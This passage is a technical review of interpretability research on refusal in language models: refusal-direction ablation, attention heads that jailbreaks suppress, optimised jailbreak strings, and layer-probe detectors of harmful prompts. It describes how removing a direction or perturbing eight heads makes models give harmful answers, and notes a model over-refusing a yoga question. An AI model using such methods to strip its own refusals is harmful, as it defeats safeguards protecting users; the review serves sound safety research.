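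The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction $r$ projected out, they refused far fewer and often gave harmful answers. Adding $r$ to the hidden states of harmless instructions made the models refuse more often. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues call $r$ the refusal direction only because of its effect, and note that it could represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

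The two interventions treated layers differently. The researchers added the direction only at the layer it came from, but they removed it at every layer and every token position. The removal experiment therefore says little about any particular layer. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the position of a hidden state along $\hat{r}$ after layer $l$ is

$$\hat{r} \cdot h_l = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_l,$$

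where $c_0$ comes from the original token vector and each later term is one layer's contribution. Projection at every layer deletes all the terms. Refusals would disappear whether one layer had written the whole signal or twenty layers had written a little each. The result is strong evidence that the signal travels along a shared direction, but it doesn't identify the layers that produce it.

Adding the direction $r$ at one layer shows that the later layers respond to it. But $r$ contains the difference accumulated over all the layers up to that point, so the experiment doesn't show what the chosen layer contributes.

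The researchers chose the layer by testing the candidate directions on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and picking the direction whose removal reduced refusal most, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to cause refusals, removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers. Directions from those layers may just correspond to the words that open a refusal, such as "I" in "I cannot". The chosen layer is therefore the one that gave the most effective direction among those that met the researchers' conditions.

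That choice matters. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) repeated the search over layers and token positions in several models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the selected direction sharply reduced refusals and preserved the model's abilities, while removing other candidates damaged those abilities and did not eliminate refusals. The average difference at a poorly chosen layer may mix the refusal signal with topic, style and other information the model needs.

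Even the shared direction is not always necessary for refusal. Arditi and colleagues removed it from models and tested them on 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without the system prompt and 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models. Some of the responses not counted as harmful may have been useless answers instead of refusals, but the gap suggests that Llama 2 has another way to reach a refusal when its system prompt is present.

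### Leaving one layer alone

A small replication in July 2026 examined individual layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Its author computed a direction at each layer from 297 harmful and 297 harmless prompts. The direction from layer 12 was the most effective. The author then compared three interventions on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set.

| What the experiment removed | Requests where refusal was suppressed | Average refusal score |
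|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, at that layer | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, at every layer except 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

Leaving layer 12 unchanged made no difference, and the author concluded from this that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary for it. That may be correct, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

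The third intervention disturbs 31 layers and leaves only layer 12 intact. The model answered instead of refusing, so layer 12 is not sufficient for refusal under these conditions. A test of necessity would disturb layer 12 and leave the other 31 intact.

Sparing layer 12 also gives its signal little time to have an effect, because the experiment removes layer 13's direction one layer later. Directions at neighbouring layers are probably similar, since most of the residual stream carries over from one layer to the next. If the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.9, projecting out layer 13's direction also deletes $0.9^2$, or 81%, of whatever layer 12 wrote along its own direction. The projection at layer 14 removes more. Only layer 13 receives the signal at full strength, so a layer that was essential in the intact model would look dispensable in this experiment.

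The success rates are also too close to the maximum to reveal a difference. A keyword list wrongly flagged the replies counted as refusals in the first two conditions, including an answer about dumping hazardous waste that contained the word "cannot". By the author's reading, both interventions suppressed every refusal. The third condition could hardly have done better, so its one extra success is not evidence of a difference.

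The refusal scores are more informative. Arditi and colleagues' score is the log-odds that the reply begins with a typical refusal word. Removing layer 12's direction everywhere gave a score of −3.67, or a probability of about 2.5%, while removing each layer's own direction gave −0.98, or about 27%. Layer 12 therefore seems to provide an unusually clean estimate of the shared direction. That makes it a promising place to measure refusal, whether or not the model needs that layer to refuse.

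The search that selected layer 12 tested one layer's direction at a time, and layer 12's direction turned the most refusals into answers. If anything, this is evidence that the layer matters. To settle the question, an experimenter could remove the direction only from what layer 12 adds to the stream, count refusals, and then repeat this for other layers and for pairs of layers. If removing it from any single layer had little effect but removing it from some pairs had a large one, that would be good evidence of redundancy.

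### Changing groups of layers

In *SoK*, a follow-up to their work on Casper, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) used two kinds of intervention to compare three groups of seven layers in Llama-2-7B. They used harmful requests that the unmodified model refused and asked GPT-4o to judge whether each reply after an intervention was harmful.

The neuron-level intervention zeroed some positions in the hidden states. To choose them, the researchers trained a linear classifier at each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then picked the positions with unusually large weights. These made up 1.9% of the positions in layer 1 and 0.9% in layer 3. The representation-level intervention shifted the entire hidden state towards the average for harmless prompts by half the state's length.

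| Layers changed | Harmful replies, neuron-level | Harmful replies, representation-level |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 46.8% | 92.8% |
| Early, 2–8 | 10.8% | 66.8% |
| Middle, 12–18 | 8.0% | 58.4% |
| Late, 22–28 | 0.4% | 54.8% |

At the neuron level, no group accounts for more than a quarter of the full effect. The three groups' effects add up to 19.2%, well short of the full 46.8%. One possible reason is that when one group loses its selected neurons, the others still supply enough signal for a refusal. Another is that the groups omit eleven layers, including layers 9 to 11, which lie inside the range that the safety-layers experiments identified in the chat version of this model. None of the three groups covers that range, so the comparison cannot show whether disabling it would be enough.

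The representation-level effect is much less sensitive to the choice of layers. One group retains between 59% and 72% of the full effect. (The paper's text gives a range of 66.8% to 72%, but that doesn't match its own table.)

The two interventions give such different results because shifting the whole hidden state is much harder to undo than zeroing a few neurons. Zeroing removes only a small part of the information at each layer. The remaining neurons may carry the same information, and layers outside the group can add the signal back. Shifting the hidden state at seven layers is enough to change the input to every later layer.

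A large effect from shifting a layer's hidden states is poor evidence that refusal originates there, because the shift can override a decision to which the layer contributed almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons in the late layers produced harmful replies to only 0.4% of requests. When Zhao, Li and Sun removed runs of consecutive layers in a separate experiment, removing layers 19 to 32 had a negligible effect. Yet shifting the hidden states in layers 22 to 28 produced harmful replies to 54.8% of requests.

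The layer-removal experiment seems to show that the early layers matter most for refusal, but its criterion for success was lenient. For each request, the researchers tried removing many different groups of consecutive layers and counted a success if any removal produced a harmful reply, which happened for 92.8% of the requests. Layer 2 appeared most often in the successful removals, for about 76% of requests. Removing what appears to be the same layer made Llama-2-7B-chat output strings of zeros in the Casper experiments, so layer 2's high score may partly reflect general damage to the model.

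### Several directions can control refusal

The layer experiments above mostly involve one direction, or one direction per layer. If refusal also depends on other directions, those experiments miss part of the mechanism. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found directions by optimisation rather than by averaging hidden states. Adding a direction had to increase refusals, and removing it had to reduce them while leaving replies to harmless prompts largely unchanged.

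They found whole regions of directions with these properties, which they call concept cones. A cone with $N$ dimensions contains every direction of the form

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0,$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to one another and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. With two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between $b_1$ and $b_2$. The researchers drew 256 random directions from each cone and tested them. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, although more of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, possibly because their hidden states have more room for separate directions.

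A cone of refusal directions does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers may use one to compute the other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, the hidden states in later layers also moved away from a second direction at right angles to it.

Representational independence is a stricter test. Two directions pass if removing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the hidden states and the other direction at any layer. Several directions came close to passing and still affected refusal much more than random directions did. Each new one had a weaker effect than the last, which could mean that the number of such directions is limited or that they become harder to find. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions together suppressed more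 refusals than removing one, and removing four or more suppressed more than removing the standard refusal direction.

The same researchers found that removing average-difference directions from several layers together worked no better than removing one. The directions at different layers are probably different estimates of largely the same signal, so the July replication, which gave each layer its own direction, did not test 32 separate mechanisms.

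A reasonable objection to this method is that a search for directions that change refusal will find whatever works, including directions the model never uses on real prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by optimising strings of text to suppress one of their independent directions. The strings suppressed it, and 36% of them produced a jailbreak, about the same rate as removing the direction itself. This shows that text alone can affect that direction, but it is less certain that the model relies on it for plainly worded harmful requests. The researchers also note that training all the directions to produce the same target replies may have hidden mechanisms that differ more.

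A layer's importance may also depend on why the model refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) divided the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B into two sets of components. Strengthening the first set produced language about dangerous content, and strengthening the second made the model deflect questions by talking about itself. At layer 9, removing the first set hardly affected replies to harmful prompts, while removing the second moderately affected replies to prompts about the model itself. At layer 20, the first set did affect refusals of harmful prompts. At layer 31, removing it also changed the wording of refusals, from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings that a request was dangerous. A layer that affects how a model phrases refusals could therefore look important in an experiment that counts stock phrases.

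### Recognising harm and refusing

These interventions all test how the model responds to a harmful request. They can stop a refusal without removing the model's internal signal that the request is harmful, which is what a detector needs. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* measured the harmfulness and refusal signals at different token positions, and several of its results are relevant to which layers matter.

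In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1, but either could cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. The model may recognise harm first and then produce a refusal signal from it. But the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in Llama 2 and Qwen2, so the link between the two signals may be weaker in those models. The layer numbers also show only where each intervention worked best, so they don't establish the order in which the model computes the signals.

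Zhao, Huang and colleagues also reversed the harmfulness and refusal directions separately on harmful instructions, while asking the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model began to answer "No" when they reversed the harmfulness direction, but not when they reversed the refusal direction. This result complements their experiment on harmless instructions and makes it less likely that the harmfulness direction only pushes the model towards a particular word.

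Harmfulness directions also varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. This makes sense if a model represents several kinds of harm differently but refuses them in much the same way. A layer could then be important for refusal in general and still carry a weak signal for one kind of harm.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction barely changed. The researchers report a similar result for the refusal signal, which is harder to explain if that signal decides whether the model refuses. Fine-tuning may have left the signal in place but changed how later layers use it. If so, the layers that hold a readable refusal signal would not be enough to produce a refusal.

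### Attention heads that respond differently to jailbreaks

A layer can also contain parts that react to a jailbreak in opposite ways. The attention part of a layer consists of separate units called heads (32 per layer in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B). Each head draws information from its own selection of earlier tokens and adds the result to the residual stream.

Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. When the prompt contained only a harmful request, these heads attended mainly to the request. When the researchers appended an optimised string, the heads attended to the string instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. The experiment used one model and one string.

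Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, extended this approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat and to several kinds of jailbreak. They took the refusal direction from a middle layer and traced it back through the model's weights to find how each earlier head could contribute to it. They then compared the heads' contributions on harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks of the same harmful requests. Of roughly 10,000 jailbreak attempts, only 176 pairs of a refused request and its successful jailbreak for Llama 3, and 378 for Llama 2, met their conditions.

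Most of the heads that distinguished harmful from harmless requests behaved similarly with and without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks suppressed 21 of the other heads in Llama 3 and 20 in Llama 2, more than 60% of them in the first four layers. Jailbreaks also strengthened the response of 17 heads in Llama 3 and 19 in Llama 2, mostly in layers 5 to 12. The researchers call the suppressed heads "adversarially compromised" and the strengthened ones "safety-aligned".

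To test the compromised heads, Yin and colleagues pushed their outputs against the refusal direction on plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised the share of harmful answers from about zero to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. Changing more than twice as many randomly chosen heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Interfering with a few heads, mostly early ones, is therefore enough to prevent refusal. The researchers caution that real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

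The evidence for a surviving harm signal is weaker. In Llama 2, the average strength of the heads' contributions in the middle layers was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 for jailbreaks, so about 56% remained. In Llama 3, the figures were 0.0086 and 0.0062, so about 72% remained. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads lowered the jailbreak figures by a further 18% and 14%, respectively. These heads evidently help sustain the signal, but most of what survives must come from elsewhere. The feed-forward blocks are one possible source, but the analysis did not cover them.

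The safety-aligned heads may also respond more to signs of a jailbreak than to the harmful request inside it. Yin and colleagues measured the effects of the original request and the jailbreak's added text separately. The request affected both groups of heads about equally, and almost all of the difference between them came from the added text, which suppressed the compromised heads and activated the safety-aligned ones. Putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates would help to show whether the safety-aligned heads respond to harm. If they responded just as strongly to these prompts, a detector that relied on them would flag unusual prompts whether or not they were harmful, and it could miss a jailbreak written in ordinary language.

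## Why studies name different layers

The table lists layers that researchers have singled out and the rule used to choose each one. The first five rows come from the causal experiments described above, and the rest come from two newer papers. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's uncertainty about the next word changes over the course of a prompt. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) introduces a multi-layer detector for text and images and compares it with a rerun of PIShield, an earlier detector that reads a single layer.

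| Model | Layers in model | Selection rule | Layers named | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 32 | Skipping the layer changes the output most | 1 | 3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 40 | Same | 3 | 8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 32 | Strengthening the layers increases refusals most | 6–14 | 19–44% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | Strengthening or weakening the layers changes refusals most | 11–15 | 34–47% |
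| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | Removing the layer's direction suppresses refusal most | 12 | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | Trend in uncertainty separates harmful from harmless prompts | 22 | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Same | 25 | 69% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | Same | 19 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | Fewest misses on validation data (PIShield rerun) | 1 | 4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, text | 34 | Fewest misses on validation data (SALLIE) | 0–16 | First half |
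| Gemma-3-4B, images | 34 | Same | 17–33 | Second half |

Depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Most of these studies count layers from zero.

### What each rule measures

The causal rules depend on how the model behaves after a layer is altered. The other rules use only hidden states, and they differ in their criteria for a good layer.

Probe accuracy is the simplest criterion for choosing a layer. In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on the last token's hidden state and keep the layer where it performs best. Accuracy measures how many prompts fall on the correct side of the classifier's boundary, but not how far they are from it.

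Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, use an effect size instead. They study jailbreaks that keep a harmful goal but change its framing, for example by presenting the request as part of a film script. A small network splits each hidden state into a part for the goal and a part for the framing. Their detector, FrameShield, then scores how unusual the framing is compared with about 1,200 harmless prompts. To choose a layer, they calculate Cohen's d:

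$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is a group's average score and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores within a group. They pick the layer with the largest $d$, but they search only the second half of the model because earlier work had pointed to middle and later layers. Their method could never have selected an early layer.

The last three rows of the table use the lowest miss rate on validation data, which is set aside for choosing a detector's settings. Azov and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flags at most one in 1,000 harmless validation prompts, then choose the layer or range that misses the fewest harmful ones. Unlike Cohen's d, which depends on every prompt's score, this rule depends heavily on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. The validation set has only 1,000 harmless image prompts,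 so the threshold allows just one false alarm, and two or three unusual images could change which layers are chosen.

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose layers by a geometric rule. At each layer, they estimate a region that contains 90% of the hidden states of harmful prompts. They then measure how far the hidden state of a jailbreak can move in a random direction before it leaves the region. They take the median distance over many jailbreaks and directions, and select the eight layers where it is smallest. In their view, a small distance shows that a layer is sensitive to safety.

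That interpretation is doubtful. The calculation doesn't use harmless prompts, so a small distance doesn't show that the layer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. A jailbreak that is already outside the region has a distance of zero, so a layer where most jailbreaks don't resemble harmful prompts would rank best. The distance also depends on scale. Hidden states generally grow longer with depth, so without rescaling, the same relative change is a shorter distance in an early layer.

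The uncertainty trend needs more steps. Nikolenko and colleagues apply the logit lens at every token of the prompt and compute the entropy of the predicted next word, which is high when the model spreads its prediction over many words. They use Kendall's $\tau$ to measure whether entropy tends to rise or fall along the prompt:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{rising pairs} - \text{falling pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

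If the entropies at four tokens are 5, 4, 4.5 and 2, one of the six pairs rises and five fall, so $\tau$ is −0.67. Entropy had a more downward trend for harmful prompts than for harmless ones in Llama and Qwen, and a more upward trend in Gemma. The signal was strongest at intermediate layers and weaker at the last layer.

The researchers tested only eight layers per model, at roughly the same relative positions in each, which makes the close agreement on 69% depth less impressive. In Llama, the tested layers nearest to layer 22 were 17 and 26, so the strongest signal could lie anywhere between those two.

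A researcher could also rank layers by gradient norm on harmful data. The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would alter the training error, and its norm is its overall size. A large norm in one layer means that training on harmful examples would initially change that layer's weights substantially. Like the freezing test, this ranking indicates which weights to protect, not where a probe would work best.

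### How two rules can disagree about one model

Suppose a model has three layers, and each adds to a harm signal when the prompt is harmful. For harmless prompts, the signal averages zero at every layer. The model refuses if the final signal is above 2.5.

| Layer | Amount the layer adds | Average signal after the layer | Spread | Cohen's d | Final signal if the layer is skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
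| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Skipping layer 1 lowers the average signal to 2, and the model usually answers. Skipping layer 2 or layer 3 leaves it at 4, and the model still refuses. A causal rule therefore selects layer 1. Cohen's d selects layer 2, because that layer removes some unrelated variation before layer 3 adds more. A rule based only on the gap between the averages would select layer 3.

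Each of these answers is correct for a different purpose. Protecting layer 1 is the right choice for a developer who wants to stop fine-tuning from weakening refusals, while a developer who wants a detector should read layer 2. The example also shows why reading rules may select later layers than causal rules do, since each hidden state includes what earlier layers have added.

### Differences in models and prompts

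The selection rule cannot explain every difference in the table. Azov and colleagues applied one rule, with the same pool of data, to three models that handle both text and images. They compared seven ranges of layers, such as the first half or the last quarter. For text, the rule selected the first half of the layers in Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5 but the second half in SmolVLM2. For images, it selected the second half in Gemma-3, the second quarter in Phi-3.5 and the last quarter in SmolVLM2.

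This is good evidence that the best layers depend on both the model and the type of prompt. The evidence is weaker for SmolVLM2, where even the best settings missed 26% of harmful text prompts and 29% of harmful image prompts in validation. For text, the best settings missed 4% in Gemma-3 and 3% in Phi-3.5. SmolVLM2's late layers may have ranked best even though none of its layers worked well.

Studies that seem to disagree about a model may have tested different versions of it. In the table, layer 12 is for the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, while layer 22 is for the base version, which Nikolenko and colleagues used. The base version has had no safety training, so the signal at layer 22 can't be a refusal mechanism created by that training. Their Gemma model was also a base version.

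Even with one model and one set of prompts, the layer researchers identify can depend on which property they look for. Farzam and colleagues found that the goal and framing signals in Llama-2-7B were strongest at different layers, so a layer that is good for detecting an unusual framing may be poor for detecting the harmful goal behind it.

### Differences in what the detector reads

In the earlier experiments on harmfulness and refusal, the two signals were clearest at different tokens near the end of the prompt. Among the newer studies, Nikolenko and colleagues use every token of the prompt, and Liu and colleagues monitor the reply as the model writes it. There is no reason to expect the same layer to be best for all of these positions.

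*SALLIE* shows how much the choice of tokens can matter. It compares detectors that use the last token's hidden state with detectors that use the average over all tokens. On one set of 140 images containing prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override those of an application, the last-token detector for Gemma-3 missed all of them, while the averaging detector missed 24%. On text, however, averaging produced false alarms on more than 80% of harmless prompts.

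Researchers can also read different parts of the same layer. In a post that LessWrong rejected under its rules on AI-generated writing, Cappelli compared parts of layer 16 of Phi-3-mini by calculating one minus the cosine similarity between the average vectors for harmful and harmless inputs. He got 0.293 for the attention output, 0.392 for the feed-forward output and 0.063 for the residual stream after the layer. He concluded that probes should read the feed-forward output.

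The evidence for that advice is weak. The posted code uses only eight prompts of each kind by default, and it cannot reproduce the comparison because it reads only the residual stream. Cosine similarity can also mislead here, as it can in the angle comparisons of base models. Much of the residual stream is common to all prompts, which could produce the low figure without making any signal harder for a linear probe to detect.

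Some researchers study attention heads rather than layers. In *Surgery*, a study of harmful fine-tuning, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) sort heads by how strongly they attend to one dominant token, usually the first, in harmful and in safe answers. The heads split about evenly into two groups. Results like these are hard to compare with a layer number because one layer contains many heads.

### Too few prompts, or the wrong ones

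Earlier studies variously blamed low, middle and deep layers for jailbreaks. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) attribute these inconsistencies to samples of only about 100 prompts. They collected 32,507 prompts, including jailbreaks from seven attack methods, and examined the last token's hidden states in Vicuna-7B.

To test their explanation, they repeated two earlier analyses with more data. In the first layer, with 100 prompts of each type, a straight line had seemed to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and most jailbreaks had seemed to fall on the harmless side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, about half of the jailbreaks fell on the harmful side. At layer 27, jailbreaks had looked similar to harmless prompts in a sample of 60 per type, but with 500 per type they differed from both harmful and harmless prompts.

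When a study uses few prompts, only a classifier's accuracy on new prompts is informative. Each hidden state in Vicuna-7B has 4,096 numbers, and a flat boundary can almost always separate 200 points in that many dimensions, even if the labels are random.

Gao and colleagues say that harmful and harmless prompts are not linearly separable in most layers, based on projections of the hidden states onto two dimensions. But groups that overlap in two dimensions can be easy to separate in 4,096 dimensions, and the classifiers that Zhou and colleagues trained on full hidden states did separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

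Gao and colleagues conclude that low and middle layers matter most, because that is where jailbreaks shift hidden states furthest from those of plain harmful prompts. They also pushed the hidden states of harmful prompts in random directions and measured the distance at which the model's resistance fell fastest. This distance was shorter in earlier layers, which they interpret as a smaller safety boundary, but hidden states also grow longer in later layers, which could also explain the result. They later searched for the layers where keeping hidden states within normal limits worked best, and report that low and middle layers again had the greatest effect. All of this layer analysis used one model, and it concerns where jailbreaks disturb processing, which isn't necessarily where a detector should read hidden states.

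Mia and colleagues review the same conflict in their March 2026 evaluation and reach a different conclusion. They plotted the hidden states of harmless prompts, plain harmful prompts and nine types of jailbreak in three models. They say that jailbreaks are visible in every layer and that detection need not rely on a specific one. Their plots used t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but distorts the distances between groups, so the plots can't show which layer separates prompts best. But if many layers work almost equally well, small differences between experiments could easily change which one performs best.

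Some of the conflict comes from how researchers summarise one another's work. Gao and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues once as evidence for middle layers and once as evidence for low and middle layers. Zhou and colleagues reported that early layers already separate the prompts and that safety training changes the middle layers. These findings address different questions, and neither shows that one layer matters most.

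Another problem arises when researchers choose a layer using the same prompts on which they report its accuracy. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 90%, and a researcher tests each on 100 prompts. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would score about 96% on average, by luck. Real layers make similar errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but the choice of layer would still be arbitrary. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing their layers using jailbreaks that share no prompts or templates with the test set.

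Separate data must also resemble the prompts the detector will receive. In the PIShield rerun, Azov and colleagues trained a classifier at each layer on the validation prompts and used the same prompts to select layer 1. The detector then flagged every harmless prompt in the test set. About 98% of the harmless text prompts in validation were multiple-choice exam questions, while the test set had none from that source. The classifier may have learned to recognise exam questions and treated everything else as harmful. The harmful text prompts in validation also included no prompt injections, which PIShield was designed to detect. The selection of layer 1 is therefore weak evidence about where Qwen2.5-7B represents harm.

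The rule can also produce a detector that works but miss a better one. For images in Phi-3.5, it selected layers 8 to 15. On the test set, that detector caught all 646 attacks but flagged 49 of the 460 harmless prompts. Another version, with settings chosen to suit Phi-3.5 and Gemma-3 together, used layers 8 to 31. It flagged no harmless prompts but missed 16 attacks. The two versions also compressed the hidden states differently, so the layers may not explain the whole difference. In FrameShield, choosing a layer by Cohen's d instead of using the last one also had mixed results, raising accuracy from 58% to 80% in Llama-2-7B but lowering it from 82% to 76% in Llama-3-8B. Farzam and colleagues suspect that their network trained poorly at some layers.

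### What would count as agreement

Two studies agree meaningfully if they use the same model, prompts, token position and part of the layer, and choose layers within a few of each other. The researchers should also repeat the selection on different samples of prompts. If the chosen layer varies widely, or outperforms its neighbours by less than the variation between samples, the result is a range of suitable layers. Causal and reading rules can agree without selecting the same layer, as long as the signal becomes easy to read at or soon after the layers that produce it.

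By this standard, few rows in the table directly contradict one another. The clearest conflict is in Llama-2-7B-chat, where one causal method identified layer 1 and another identified layers 6 to 14. General damage to the model may explain the layer 1 result.

The differences refute the idea that one layer is best in every model. They also count against a universal relative depth, because the same rule led to layers in opposite halves of different models. They do not refute the narrower hypothesis that a particular model has one layer, or a short run of layers, that is best for a particular kind of prompt. But a developer cannot take that layer from a published study of another model, and a layer that works best on one set of validation prompts may fail on another.

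## How well one layer detects harmful prompts, compared with many

The detection claim depends on how many harmful prompts a probe catches at the chosen layer, and how many more would be caught by reading the other layers too. In the fullest comparison so far, a probe on one good layer performs nearly as well as a detector that reads every layer. Reading the other layers adds about one point of AUROC on familiar prompts, which matters more than it sounds, and adds more on prompts from unfamiliar sources.

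### The best case for a single layer

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, make a strong case that one layer is enough to detect harmful prompts. They tested four text-generating models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and four encoders, which turn text into vectors but don't write replies. For each type of prompt, they took 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples and used linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to compute a direction at every layer. LDA takes the difference between the two groups' average hidden states and gives less weight to directions in which prompts within a group vary a lot. They then scored 100 more prompts at every layer, chose the layer with the highest AUROC and trained a linear probe there.

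The table gives F1 scores for the largest model, Llama-3.2-3B. It also gives the best score among several guard models, which are separate language models trained to detect harmful text.

| Test | One-layer probe | Best guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Law | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Computer code | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Education | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Social media (three kinds) | 0.79–0.83 | 0.70–0.72 |
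| Prompt injection | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| ToxiGen (subtle hate speech) | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The researchers also trained a separate probe for each of 16 languages other than English, using 200 examples per language. With logistic regression on Llama-3.2-3B, F1 ranged from 0.75 in Arabic to 0.84 in German.

These are good results for so little training data, but the comparison favours the probes. Each probe learned from examples in the same collection as its test prompts, while the guard models relied on their general training. The lower scores are also less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags every prompt gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the test prompts are harmful.

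The layer-by-layer results support the claim that one layer can detect harmful prompts more strongly than the idea that one layer is special. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC on social media prompts rose from 0.73 after the first layer to 0.89 after the seventh, then stayed between 0.89 and 0.92 at every later layer. On education prompts, it was 0.98 or 0.99 from the ninth layer onwards. The selection method found a good layer each time, but a layer chosen at random from the second half of the model would have done almost as well.

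Some of these prompts are also easy to separate by vocabulary. In BERT-base, one of the encoders, the AUROC was already 0.97 on education prompts and 0.98 on human resources prompts before the first layer ran. At that stage, the vectors reflect only the prompt's words and their positions. A probe that scores well on such data may have learned a shortcut instead of recognising harm.

Ermellino and colleagues argue that their direction also has a causal role. They subtracted it from the hidden states of harmful prompts and found that the label changed to harmless. However, they passed the altered hidden states back to the probe, not to the rest of the model. If $s = w \cdot h + b$ is the probe's original score and $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1, the new score is

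$$w \cdot (h - \alpha\hat{w}) + b = s - \alpha\lVert w \rVert.$$

A large enough $\alpha$ will therefore always change the label, whether or not the model uses the direction.

### What the other layers add

Unlike Ermellino and colleagues, Sim and Park tested a detector that reads several layers, using nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each detector on 70% of the prompts from their seven benchmarks, tested it on the rest and repeated this with three random splits.

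The simplest way to combine layers is stacking. A linear probe at each layer $l$ produces a score $m_l$, and a logistic regression learns how much weight $w_l$ to give each score:

$$p = \sigma\left(\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l m_l + b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $p$ is the estimated probability of harm. Sim and Park also stacked a cruder reading, the hidden state's position along the line between the average harmful and average harmless prompt.

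Their own detector, Geometry-Lite, takes three readings at every layer: the linear probe's score, the prompt's distances from the harmful and harmless averages, and its similarity to the eight nearest training prompts of each kind. For each reading, it computes 13 numbers that summarise how the reading varies across the layers, such as its final value and the share of layers where it falls on the harmful side. A logistic regression then classifies the prompt from all 39 numbers.

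The table gives average AUROC across the nine models. The hard subset is BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, which the researchers chose before comparing methods. For the last column, they trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh.

| Detector | All seven benchmarks | Hard subset | Benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, final layer | 0.933 | 0.859 | not tested |
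| Linear probe, best layer | 0.941 | 0.868 | 0.842 |
| Group-average readings, stacked | 0.911 | 0.854 | 0.889 |
| Linear probes, stacked | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.898 |

Reading every layer does not help if the individual readings are poor. On familiar benchmarks, the choice of probe mattered more than the number of layers. The stacked group-average readings did worse than one good linear probe and little better than a single-layer group-average detector, which had an AUROC of 0.907, although that detector read a different token.

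### Why a small gain in AUROC can matter

Geometry-Lite's AUROC is only 0.014 higher than that of the best single layer, but at a 3% false-alarm rate it catches 64.3% of harmful prompts instead of 56.4%, a gain of 7.9 percentage points. The two figures are compatible because AUROC is also the detection rate averaged over every possible false-alarm rate:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 D(f)\,df,$$

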